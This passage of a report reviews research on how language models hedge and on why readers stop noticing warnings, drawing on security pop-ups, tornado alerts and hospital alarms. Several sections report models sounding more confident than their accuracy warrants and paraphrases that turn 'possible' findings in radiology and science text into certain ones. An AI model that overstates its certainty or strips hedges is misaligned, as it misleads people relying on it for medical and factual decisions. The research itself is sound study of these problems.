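The averages combine confident and doubtful answers, so they show how wide a range typically was, not what any one phrase meant to readers. A single reader's range typically spanned 22 to 29 percentage points. The last column gives the share of answers for which readers' ranges formed two groups with a gap between them. In English, the gap usually separated one reader from the rest, but "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct" divided readers more evenly. In Japanese, some readers took doubly hedged answers such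 as "I can't assert it, but it may be a" to express almost no confidence, while others took them to express moderate doubt.

Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful answers than speakers of most other languages, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most confident ones. The answers weren't translations of one another, so these differences may partly reflect how GPT-5 mini hedges in each language. The attention checks could also have hidden some disagreement, because they excluded anyone who put the lower limit for a highly certain phrase below 40% or the upper limit for a very doubtful phrase above 60%.

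Terranova and colleagues turned the ranges into something a program could use by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, to each answer. They chose the curve that maximised log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … , where *p*₁ is the share of the curve's area that falls inside the first reader's range, *p*₂ the share inside the second reader's, and so on. The curve is wider for a vague phrase than for one that everyone reads alike.

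The researchers then compared four signals of confidence in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions per language. One was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option (A, B, C or D). Chatbot users never see this probability. The others were agreement among ten repeated answers, a percentage the model stated, and a hedge converted to a number using the fitted curves. They scored each signal by its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a model is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, the gap for those answers is 20 points.

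The hidden option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, hedges, and then stated percentages. Models tended to state multiples of five, and sometimes gave less than 25% for a question with only four options. The average calibration error of the option probabilities rose from 0.11 under the plain prompt to 0.28 when the prompt requested a hedge and included examples. Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages overall, although the lead over French could have been chance.

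Hedges may deserve a slightly higher place in this ranking. The calculation spreads each hedged answer across several confidence levels according to the phrase's curve. If a model is right 70% of the time and uses a phrase whose curve centres on 70%, the parts of the curve on either side still add to the error. Hedges also did better than average word probabilities in a smaller test without answer options, which is closer to ordinary chatbot use, with an error of 0.490 against 0.537. Both results are very poor, since an error of 0.49 means that confidence and accuracy differed by 49 percentage points on average.

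Readers also draw conclusions when there is no hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities, along with the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin. They had to choose between relying on Marvin and looking up the answer later. About 90% relied on Marvin after openings such as "I'm certain it's", and about 90% also did after plain ones such as "The answer is". After openings such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", about 90% chose to look it up.

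Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers, feedback and points. When Marvin's stated certainty always matched the facts, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds. Their score rose only to 86% afterwards, although Marvin made no more such mistakes. A group that saw five hedged right answers instead recovered fully, from 66% in the first 20 rounds to 98% afterwards. The researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of players to exclude careless ones, which probably raised all these figures.

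The experiment shows that people can use hedges that are accurate and easy to see. It doesn't test what happens in a long, uniform reply, because Marvin's opening words were almost the only information players had.

### Why training may favour confident text

Models probably hedge so little partly because developers tune them using human judgements of paired answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from these judgements to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

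Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested an open reward model on replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human comparisons behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so people seem to have favoured answers without any statement of confidence. The difference is small, and the hedged answers may have been rejected for other reasons, such as being less complete. But training can amplify a small preference by applying it repeatedly. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and an early tuned version produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the version trained on human feedback did the opposite.

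Later evidence is less clear. Liu, Yona and colleagues tested Tülu 3 at successive stages of its training. When the 8-billion-parameter model was instructed to express uncertainty, its faithfulness rose slightly at each stage, from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55. Without the instruction, it stayed at 0.40 and then fell to 0.38. Later training may have made the model better at hedging on request without making it more likely to hedge unprompted. Terranova and colleagues likewise found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages but worsened the calibration of option probabilities and repeated answers.

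*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model on the output of another, changes a model's internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisive the model sounds.

Tests can also discourage caution. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, so a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining scores higher whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. The first rule doesn't reward hedging either. "Probably Canberra" and "Canberra" get the same point, so a developer who selects models by their scores has no reason to keep the "probably"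 or to check that it appears on the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Training a model to report its confidence

If training can discourage hedges, it should also be able to improve them. Tao and colleagues measured how much Qwen3-8B's repeated answers to each of 200 questions varied, then trained it on sentences written by stronger models that expressed the corresponding level of confidence. On a separate set of questions, with no instruction to hedge, the chance that a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58.

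Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, split the task into two stages. After some preliminary training in the format, the model learns to attach accurate confidence scores to its sentences. A second model then turns the scores into words. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, which here means the model predicting how accurate its confidence scores are.

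1. The model writes several answers to the same question and gives each sentence a confidence score from 0 to 1.
2. A comparison of sampled answers provides an estimate of the model's actual confidence in each sentence.
3. Each answer earns a reward, chiefly for scores that match those estimates, but also for being correct, factually calibrated and in the right format. Training reinforces answers that earn more than the group's average and discourages those that earn less.
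4. The model predicts what share of its scores match the estimates within a set margin. The quality of this prediction is *Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².
5. If an answer's scores match the estimates better than average, the training multiplies that part of the answer's advantage over the group by 1 + *Z*.

Suppose an answer has four sentences and three of the scores match, so the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.75, *Z* is 1 and the advantage doubles. If it predicts 0.25, *Z* is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and the advantage is multiplied by 1.75. If two answers have equally good scores, training therefore favours the one that the model judged more accurately. The researchers propose that a model that can tell how well it is doing will also improve more easily.

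In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the answer, a choice of hedges suited to each sentence's score, and details such as the intended audience. It then rewrites the answer to work the hedges in naturally. A developer can adapt the style for doctors or patients without repeating the expensive first stage.

The table gives average faithfulness over ten datasets, using a revised version of the measure in *MetaFaith*.

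| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback | After rewriting into hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging. The headline gain of 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning is for Qwen3-8B, which ordinary training had made slightly worse. The gain for Llama was about 9%. The trained models probably didn't get their scores by hedging everything, because they did about equally well at low, medium and high confidence, and a model that always sounded half sure would do badly at both extremes.

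The choice of training questions greatly affected the model's accuracy. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues used 2,000 questions, half that the model had rated highest for the faithfulness of its own hedging and half that it had rated lowest. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-8B still reached a faithfulness of 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%, a drop that a developer who looked only at the faithfulness score could have missed. With the selected questions, its accuracy was 57%.

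People who compared the rewritten answers with those of an earlier training method preferred the new hedges at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. They judged the quality of the hedges but did not use them to catch mistakes. Variety could even confuse readers, who may see "likely", "I believe" and "it seems" in one answer and look for differences in confidence that aren't there. Like any method based on repeated answers, this one can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

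### Hedges lost in rewriting

Many people use chatbots to summarise or simplify texts that contain hedges, such as drug leaflets or scan reports. Belem, Wu and colleagues found in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) that models often change how certain the text sounds. In one example, a radiology report offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

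The researchers had models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings or rewrite them as news, and paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplify them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini judged which version sounded more certain, and it agreed with the average human judgment more closely than a typical individual did. Across five models, between 12.5% and 75.3% of the rewritten sentences differed from the original in certainty, depending on the model and task. Most models made text more certain one and a half to two times as often as they made it less certain.

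Larger models did not solve the problem. On the two tasks where Belem and colleagues tested them, the results were as follows.

| Model | Science news: more certain | Science news: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

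GPT-5.4 made science news less certain twice as often as more certain, so the bias towards confidence isn't universal. On the radiology sentences, where dropping the word "possible" could do more harm, all three models leaned towards greater certainty. Journalists strengthen claims too, but in a rough comparison, only 23.9% of human-written news versions differed in certainty from the original finding.

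Repeated rewriting can remove more hedges. After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the radiology sentences sounded more certain than the originals, and after five rounds 40% did. The scientific findings changed mostly in the first round. A summary might lose hedges in the same way if a hospital used different models to draft it, shorten it and translate it into plain language, though the experiment only had each model rewrite its own output.

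Belem and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Possible causes include the preference for confident answers in human feedback and the habits of science journalism. They also checked whether models are more likely to strengthen claims that they support when asked about them directly, and found no meaningful link.

Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of altered news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty mainly made models weaken claims about as often as they strengthened them. Specifying the hedges may work better than a general instruction to preserve certainty. When Liu, Caciularu and colleagues gave the rewriting model a list of suitable hedges for each sentence, faithfulness fell by only 0.02 for Llama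 and not at all for Qwen.

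## Why do people stop noticing warnings that look like everything else?

Even if a model hedges in all the right places and no later rewriting removes the hedges, a reader who overlooks the "probably" in the antifungal answer is no better off than one whose answer left it out. People may overlook a warning because it looks too much like what surrounds it, or because they have seen too many like it. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have measured how quickly people stop looking at pop-up warnings and whether people who get used to ignoring harmless messages also ignore serious ones.

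### Contrast with the surroundings

Things that contrast with their surroundings are easier to notice and to remember. When all but one of the items in a list are alike in some respect, people remember the odd one better, which psychologists call the isolation effect. For example, people are more likely to recall a nonsense syllable from a list if the other nine items are numbers than if they are also nonsense syllables. The German psychologist Hedwig von Restorff published the classic experiments in 1933.

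The psychologist R. Reed Hunt pointed out in a 1995 review of von Restorff's work that the odd item in a list is memorable even when it comes near the start, before there is any pattern for it to break. A hedge that differs from the rest of an answer might therefore stay in a reader's mind even if it didn't stand out at first. Hedges lose this advantage when every line contains a similar one.

Designers of warning labels create contrast with signal words, colour and placement. American safety labels pair "DANGER" with red for the most serious hazards, "WARNING" with orange and "CAUTION" with yellow. Designers try to put a warning close to the hazard, or before the instruction it applies to, because people who have started a task may not read to the end. A hedge such as "probably" is at least well placed, because it is in the sentence it qualifies.

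### How habituation works

Even a noticeable warning loses some of its effect when people see it often, because they habituate to it. In habituation, the response declines with repetition, partly recovers after a break, and stays weak for new stimuli that resemble the old one, which psychologists call generalisation. For example, someone who moves next to a railway line may wake at every train for the first week and then sleep through them. After two weeks away, the trains disturb them again for a night or two. If the railway adds a freight service that sounds much the same, they may sleep through it from the start, although a smoke alarm would still wake them.

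Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain habituation with a theory from neurobiology. A person forms a mental model of something on first seeing it. The brain then automatically compares later sights with that model and responds less when they match closely, but the response recovers when they don't. This process doesn't require awareness. People's eyes rest less often on a picture they have seen before, even when they don't consciously recognise it.

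Habituation also differs from habit, although the two are easy to confuse when someone dismisses a pop-up without reading it. A habit is a learned action, such as clicking "OK" whenever a box appears. Habituation is a weaker response to the box itself and requires no action. Vance and colleagues place habituation at the attention stage of the C-HIP model and habit at the later behaviour stage. Readers don't have to click anything when they see a hedge, so habituation is more relevant here.

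Researchers disagree about why the brain responds less to repeated sights. The cells involved may be temporarily less responsive after firing, or the brain may respond less to whatever it expects to see. Recent work suggests that both contribute. Expectation would matter more for chatbot answers, because they repeat a format rather than an exact image.

### Brain scans and eye movements

A group centred on Brigham Young University in Utah studied habituation to computer warnings with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood oxygen to track brain activity. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports that activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and fell further after that. According to a news report on the study, *MRIs show our brains shutting down when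 we see security prompts* (2015), 25 people each viewed 560 images.

The drop in brain activity doesn't mean that people had stopped seeing the warnings. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014), in *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, found that activity also declined for repeated pictures of ordinary software, though less steeply than for warnings, perhaps because a familiar picture takes less effort to recognise. In the scans, the visual response weakened very early, but a weaker response could still be enough for someone to notice the warning and act on it.

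The group also tested polymorphic warnings, which look different each time they appear. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) reports that people habituated less to these than to fixed warnings. This was true of 25 people in a scanner and of 80 people at their own computers, whose mouse movements served as a proxy for attention. The 2015 paper also scanned 25 people, so the two papers may describe the same scans and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result from eye tracking, with habituation setting in after a few exposures.

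Of 12 variations in appearance drawn from earlier research on warnings, the four that held attention best were a symbol such as an exclamation mark, a red background, a jiggling movement and a zoom that made the warning grow. Two other variations pictured in the news report, a different border and a different signal word, were not among the best four. Changing the signal word seems to do less to hold attention, though the word may still indicate how serious a hazard is.

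To test whether attention returns after a rest, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. Twenty warnings looked identical at all four daily showings, and another 20 appeared once a day in each of the four best variations. The set also included 20 new pictures of ordinary software each day. A tired participant would respond less to these too, so they helped the researchers distinguish habituation from fatigue.

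Participants fixated on each warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a fall of 19%. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but only by about 0.37 fixations. They habituated more slowly to warnings whose appearance changed, but their attention to these recovered no better between days.

### Three weeks in an app store

Vance and colleagues note that someone who pays less attention to a familiar warning might still recognise it at a glance and respond safely. They therefore ran a second experiment to measure what people did.

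For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps each weekday. The apps came from an online store that the researchers had built but presented as independent. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app wanted permission to do. Most of the permissions were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. Four were dangerous:

- charging purchases to the user's credit card
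- deleting the user's photos
- recording from the microphone at any time
- selling the user's browsing data

The students were instructed to reject any app that requested a permission on a list of dangerous ones, and they had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, a realistic number for a phone user, and about 37% of those warnings included a dangerous permission.

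Fifty-five students always saw the same warning design, while the other 47 saw a warning that varied among 16 designs, half of them animated. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, the students with the fixed design rejected 55% and those with the changing designs rejected 76%.

In the researchers' statistical model, each warning lowered the logarithm of the odds of a safe response by 0.027 with the fixed design and by 0.012 with the changing ones. Over 50 warnings, that would reduce the odds to about 26% of their starting value with the fixed design (*e*^(−50 × 0.027) = 0.26) and to about 55% with the changing ones. After a break of a day or more, the odds of a safe response were about 2.2 times as high as without one.

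The list in these warnings always showed whether an app was dangerous, but the students had to read it every time to find out, because the dangerous line appeared among harmless ones and its wording varied. The falling rejection rate therefore looks like the second of the two failures, in which people miss the information a warning contains.

Some students may instead have read the list and decided that it didn't matter, because nothing bad happened to those who installed dangerous apps. People come to discount false alarms in much the same way. This could explain part of the decline in both groups, but it doesn't explain the 21-point gap between them well, because ignoring a warning was equally harmless with either design. The analysis also left out another 32 students who dropped out early, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the changing designs would eventually become just as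 easy to ignore.

### Inattention that spreads to look-alikes

The students in the app store became inattentive to a warning they saw repeatedly. A chatbot user may instead read dozens of sound answers and then a rare doubtful one in the same format. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) examines whether inattention can spread from familiar messages to a new one that looks like them. Earlier studies had found hints of this. In one, some participants ignored a warning about a fraudulent website because they confused it with one they had seen before.

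Vance and colleagues recruited 600 people online for a task of about five minutes. Participants classified pictures of Batman on web pages as photographs or cartoons. They had ten seconds per picture, and mistakes appeared to reduce their bonus. They believed the pages came from live outside websites and might be risky, but the pages were screenshots. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" before moving on. The notification imitated the box that Firefox uses to request a user's location.

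After either the first or the fifteenth picture, a different message replaced the score notification, and the task ended once the participant responded to it. Participants who got the message after the first picture had not seen any score notifications, while those who got it after the fifteenth had dismissed 14. There were five kinds of message. Two looked much like the score notification: a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser add-on. Two looked quite different: a prompt to save a program file and a prompt to open a spreadsheet containing macros, small programs that can carry malicious code. The fifth was a picture of a yellow duck. The two timings and five messages made ten groups of about 60 people, and each person saw only one of these messages.

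The duck was a check on fatigue. If people responded faster at the fifteenth position only because they were tired or wanted to finish, they should have dismissed the duck faster too. If they had instead stopped paying attention to the look of the notification, they should have dismissed only the look-alikes faster.

The table gives approximate percentages and times, calculated from the odds and slopes in the paper. Clicking through means accepting the risky request.

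| Message | Looks like the notification? | Clicked through, 1st position | Clicked through, 15th position | Response time, 1st position | Response time, 15th position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | Most similar | 25% | 46% | 4.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Add-on request | Similar | 25% | 39% | 4.9 s | 4.2 s |
| Save a program file | Different | 3% | 3% | 4.5 s | 4.0 s |
| Open a file with macros | Different | 13% | 8% | 3.9 s | 3.9 s |
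| Yellow duck | Different | – | – | 4.2 s | 4.0 s |

After 14 harmless notifications, people accepted the look-alike requests more often, even though they had not seen those requests earlier in the task. They did not accept the other two more often. Response times to the duck changed little, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

The evidence is stronger for some of these messages than for others. The odds of accepting the location request were 2.60 times as high at the fifteenth position, with an interval of 1.20 to 5.62. For the add-on request the ratio was 1.95, but its interval of 0.89 to 4.24 included 1, which would mean no effect. So few people agreed to save the program file that the interval for that message was 0.14 to 7.34, and the experiment could have missed an increase as large as the one for the location request. Response times to the program file message also fell by about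 half a second. The paper reports this change as no different from zero, although its own figures make it unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.021).

The contrast is clearest between the location request and the macro prompt. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, their ratios differ by about two standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant.

The four security messages differed in content as well as appearance. A location request is routine, whereas an unexpected offer to open a file with macros may seem alarming in any design. People who had become careless during the task might therefore have accepted the first and still refused the second. A better test of appearance alone would show the same request in two designs, one like the notification and one unlike it. Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that participants could have become faster partly because they had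 learned where to click.

In a survey after the task, people reported whether they had noticed the message. When it appeared in the fifteenth position, those who got the add-on request were about 16 times as likely to have missed it as those who got either of the different-looking messages. This is the most direct evidence here that a look-alike warning can go unnoticed. But people seem to have missed the location request less often than the add-on request, even though it resembled the notification more closely, so resemblance can't fully explain why people missed the messages.

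A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another brain-imaging study. It finds that making warnings look different from notifications, or require a different response, reduces the spread of inattention. It also argues that, because the process is unconscious, it may affect even people who can easily tell a warning from a notification when asked.

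### How far a hedge resembles a pop-up

Click-through rates for security warnings don't transfer to chatbots, because a security warning interrupts what someone is doing and requires a click, while a hedge is part of the text they have chosen to read. Some of the change in *The Fog of Warnings* may have come from a practised hand movement, which readers don't make when they reach the word "probably".

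People ignore warnings partly because the warnings interrupt them. In a study led by Jeff Jenkins and reported by Security Magazine, 74% of people ignored security messages that appeared as they were about to close a web page, and 87% ignored them while transferring a confirmation code. Jenkins recommended waiting until people were not busy. A hedge avoids this problem because the reader is already thinking about the claim it qualifies. But a reader can skip a hedge without doing anything, while a pop-up requires a response.

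The largest difference between the Batman task and reading a model's answer is what people have learned to ignore. The score notifications in the task were a nuisance, so it made sense to stop reading them, and people then paid less attention to the warnings that looked like them. The text around a hedge is the answer the reader asked for, so readers would have to stop paying attention to the answer before their inattention could spread to the hedge. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect readers to miss the "probably" when the whole answer is "probably fine at normal doses".

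Hedges are a greater concern when they appear in the parts of an answer that people tend to skip, such as a model's stock closing phrases and empty gestures of doubt. Suppose a chatbot ends most of its medical answers by advising the reader to consult a professional. Someone who has read that advice 20 times may stop before the last paragraph and miss the one time it mentions the risk to heart rhythm. The standing disclaimer beneath the chat window is even more likely to be ignored, because it never changes.

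The decline in looking probably carries over to text, at least in part, because it doesn't depend on clicking. Two security experiments come fairly close to testing reading. In the app store experiment, the dangerous permission was a line of ordinary text in a familiar list. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. In both experiments, the familiar format seems to have discouraged people from reading words that mattered.

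Even these are imperfect matches, because people had to get past the permission list and the dialog box to do what they wanted. Research on ordinary reading is a closer match. Eye-tracking studies have repeatedly found that readers skip short, predictable words more often than long or surprising ones. But they usually take in the meaning of the words they skip, so a reader who skips "may" could still understand that the sentence is tentative.

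Overnight recovery probably helps chatbot users only a little. Someone who uses a chatbot every day gets the same short rests as the participants in the scanner, whose attention still declined over the week. A person who asks one medical question a month might notice a hedge again, but no experiment described here tested a gap that long.

Changing a warning's appearance should help with text too, because the warning no longer looks the way people expect. However, the designs in the app store varied at random, so the students couldn't use them to tell which apps were dangerous. The designs worked because the students already had a reason to read every list, and the changing look kept them reading. A chatbot that varied its layout at random might keep people reading more closely, but they would pay as much attention to the correct answer about ibuprofen as to the unreliable one about the antifungal.

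## What happens when alarms sound too often or too much alike?

People may notice every alarm and still not respond, because most earlier ones were false. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, the household learns to open a window instead of leaving the building. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, the subject of Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). It differs from habituation, which dulls the response to anything repeated, because false alarms give people a reason to disbelieve the next one.

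Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) explain in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that designers often set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, which tends to produce many false alarms. Earlier studies found that when fewer than half of alarms are real (a positive predictive value, or PPV, below 0.5), people tend to respond slowly or ignore them.

### Hedging by a fixed rule as models improve

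A hedge on a right answer is a false alarm, so the PPV of a model's hedges is the share of hedged answers that are wrong. In the earlier calculation, with 10 wrong answers in 100, the PPV was 47%. Suppose a newer model gets only 1 answer in 100 wrong but still hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it hedges 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones. Of the 107 hedged answers, 8 are wrong, so the PPV falls to about 7.5%.

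The general formula is

PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the share of all answers that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong answers that the model hedges, and *f* is the share of right answers that it hedges. With *h* at 80% and *f* at 10%, the results are as follows.

| Wrong answers overall | Answers with a hedge | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
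|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |

A hedge still multiplies the odds of error by eight in every row. But people who check hedged answers learn from what they find. With the 1-in-100 model, a person who asks ten questions a day would see about one hedged answer a day and find an error in one roughly every 12 days. To bring the PPV back to 47%, the model would have to hedge only 9 of the 990 right answers instead of 99. Developers who make a model more accurate therefore also need to make it hedge more selectively. That could be hard if the remaining mistakes are the ones the model shows the least doubt about.

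A 7.5% chance of error can be worth checking for someone combining an antifungal with a heart medicine, but it is trivial for someone asking when a film came out. The same person may ask both questions, and after looking up a dozen film dates that the model hedged and finding them all correct, may not bother to look up the antifungal.

This argument assumes that people find out when a hedge was unnecessary. The household can see the toast, but someone who takes the two medicines and feels fine doesn't learn whether the combination was safe or they were lucky. Wording could also soften the effect. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that when a signal indicates only that something might be wrong, people may not count it as an error if nothing turns out to be wrong. Readers may likewise not feel misled by "probably", although they can still learn that ignoring it usually does no harm.

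### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways in which people depend on an alarm, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) defines compliance as the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance as the tendency not to act as long as it stays silent. Reliance in this sense is narrower than trust in a machine as a whole. A driver complies with a collision alarm by braking when it sounds, and relies on it by glancing at the radio because it is silent.

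For a chatbot user, compliance would mean checking a hedged answer, and reliance would mean accepting an unhedged one without checking. In principle, unnecessary hedges should reduce only compliance, and unhedged mistakes should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two are this independent in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*.

Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group worked without help. The others heard a synthetic voice when an automated monitor detected a failure, and they knew in advance whether the monitor was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The table also gives each group's sensitivity, which measures how well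 people told failures from normal readings (higher is better).

| Group | Real alarms | False alarms | Failures without an alarm | Response time on trials with a real alarm | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect monitor | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

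(The response time for the group without a monitor comes from the corresponding trials.)

False alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students whose monitor gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as those with a perfect monitor, and longer than those with no monitor at all. They still reported 93% of the failures their monitor announced, so they hadn't stopped listening to it. They seem to have checked the gauge each time, although they also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Misses did not slow the response to real alarms.

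False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. The monitor that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. But they steered worse than the group with the perfect monitor even before any alarm or failure, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose monitor was prone to misses, a difference that could be due to chance. The averages for the other two groups were 98 and 131, but the paper's text appears to swap them.

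Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may conclude that the monitor is unreliable. But the students may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm they expected. When the monitor was prone to false alarms, the voice spoke in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so preparing this way was reasonable. The researchers considered this explanation and pointed out that the students then took longer to decide, but the students might have looked early and still checked again afterwards.

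If the effect on reliance carries over to chatbots, hedging correct answers too often would make people doubt the plain ibuprofen answer as well. In the earlier experiment with the AI Marvin, however, players recovered completely from unnecessary hedges. People may forgive false alarms once they stop. They received feedback in both experiments, but Marvin's hedges became reliable after the first 20 rounds, while Dixon's monitors kept making the same mistakes.

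### False alarms outside the laboratory

Tornado warnings test the cry-wolf effect when lives are at risk. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. If people responded to the warnings as students respond to a faulty monitor, they would often stay where they were.

The evidence is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. When an area's share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The analysis controlled for several other factors, including tornado strength, but places where tornadoes are hard to predict may also differ in unmeasured ways.

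Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of southeastern states and matched their answers with the record of warnings in their counties. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether residents took protective action after a warning. Residents generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of how often false alarms occurred were unrelated to the county's record.

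People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to report taking protective action, as were people who thought the alerts were accurate. This odd combination could partly reflect some people's tendency to give high answers to every question. Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found no link between the actual and perceived shares of false alarms, but in their survey the actual share did predict whether people took protective action.

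People don't agree on what counts as a false alarm. Some residents in Trainor's survey treated a tornado that changed direction as a near miss. In the laboratory, students know whether an alarm was false because the screen flashes green or red after each trial. Hedges in chatbot answers are more like tornado warnings in that people often don't know whether they were justified, but their frequency is closer to that of laboratory alarms. Hedges also seldom concern a threat as frightening as a tornado, so the tornado surveys are weak evidence that readers would tolerate years of unnecessary hedging.

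### Hospital alarms that sound alike

Even an alarm that is rare and always right can cause trouble if people mistake it for another. Hospitals had this problem with the alarm sounds in IEC 60601-1-8, an international safety standard for medical equipment. Its 2006 and 2012 versions specified eight melodies, one general and seven for particular problems such as low oxygen or a power failure. All eight had the same rhythm of three notes followed by two, the same tone quality and the same octave range, so they differed only in tune.

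Edworthy, Reid and colleagues (2017), in *The recognizability and localizability of auditory alarms*, describe earlier studies in which clinicians struggled to tell the alarm melodies apart even after repeated practice. Those with musical training did better, but it would be unreasonable to require such training of intensive-care staff. *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* (2025) calls the melodies "unnecessarily uniform", even allowing for the limited loudspeakers of the time.

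Edworthy and colleagues designed four sets of alarm sounds to replace the old melodies. One used auditory icons, everyday sounds that suggest the problem, such as drumming for the heart and a rattling pillbox for drug administration. Another added a short alarm signal to these icons. A third copied the rhythm of the words, so that "cardiovascular" had six pulses, and the last used simple metaphors, such as a falling pitch for a power failure. They assigned 194 people to learn one of the new sets or the old melodies, and told them the meaning of each sound only once. People recognised all four new sets better than the melodies, and did best with the auditory icons.

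The new sounds differed more from one another, but they were also more closely tied to their meanings. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these two changes, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from making the sounds less alike.

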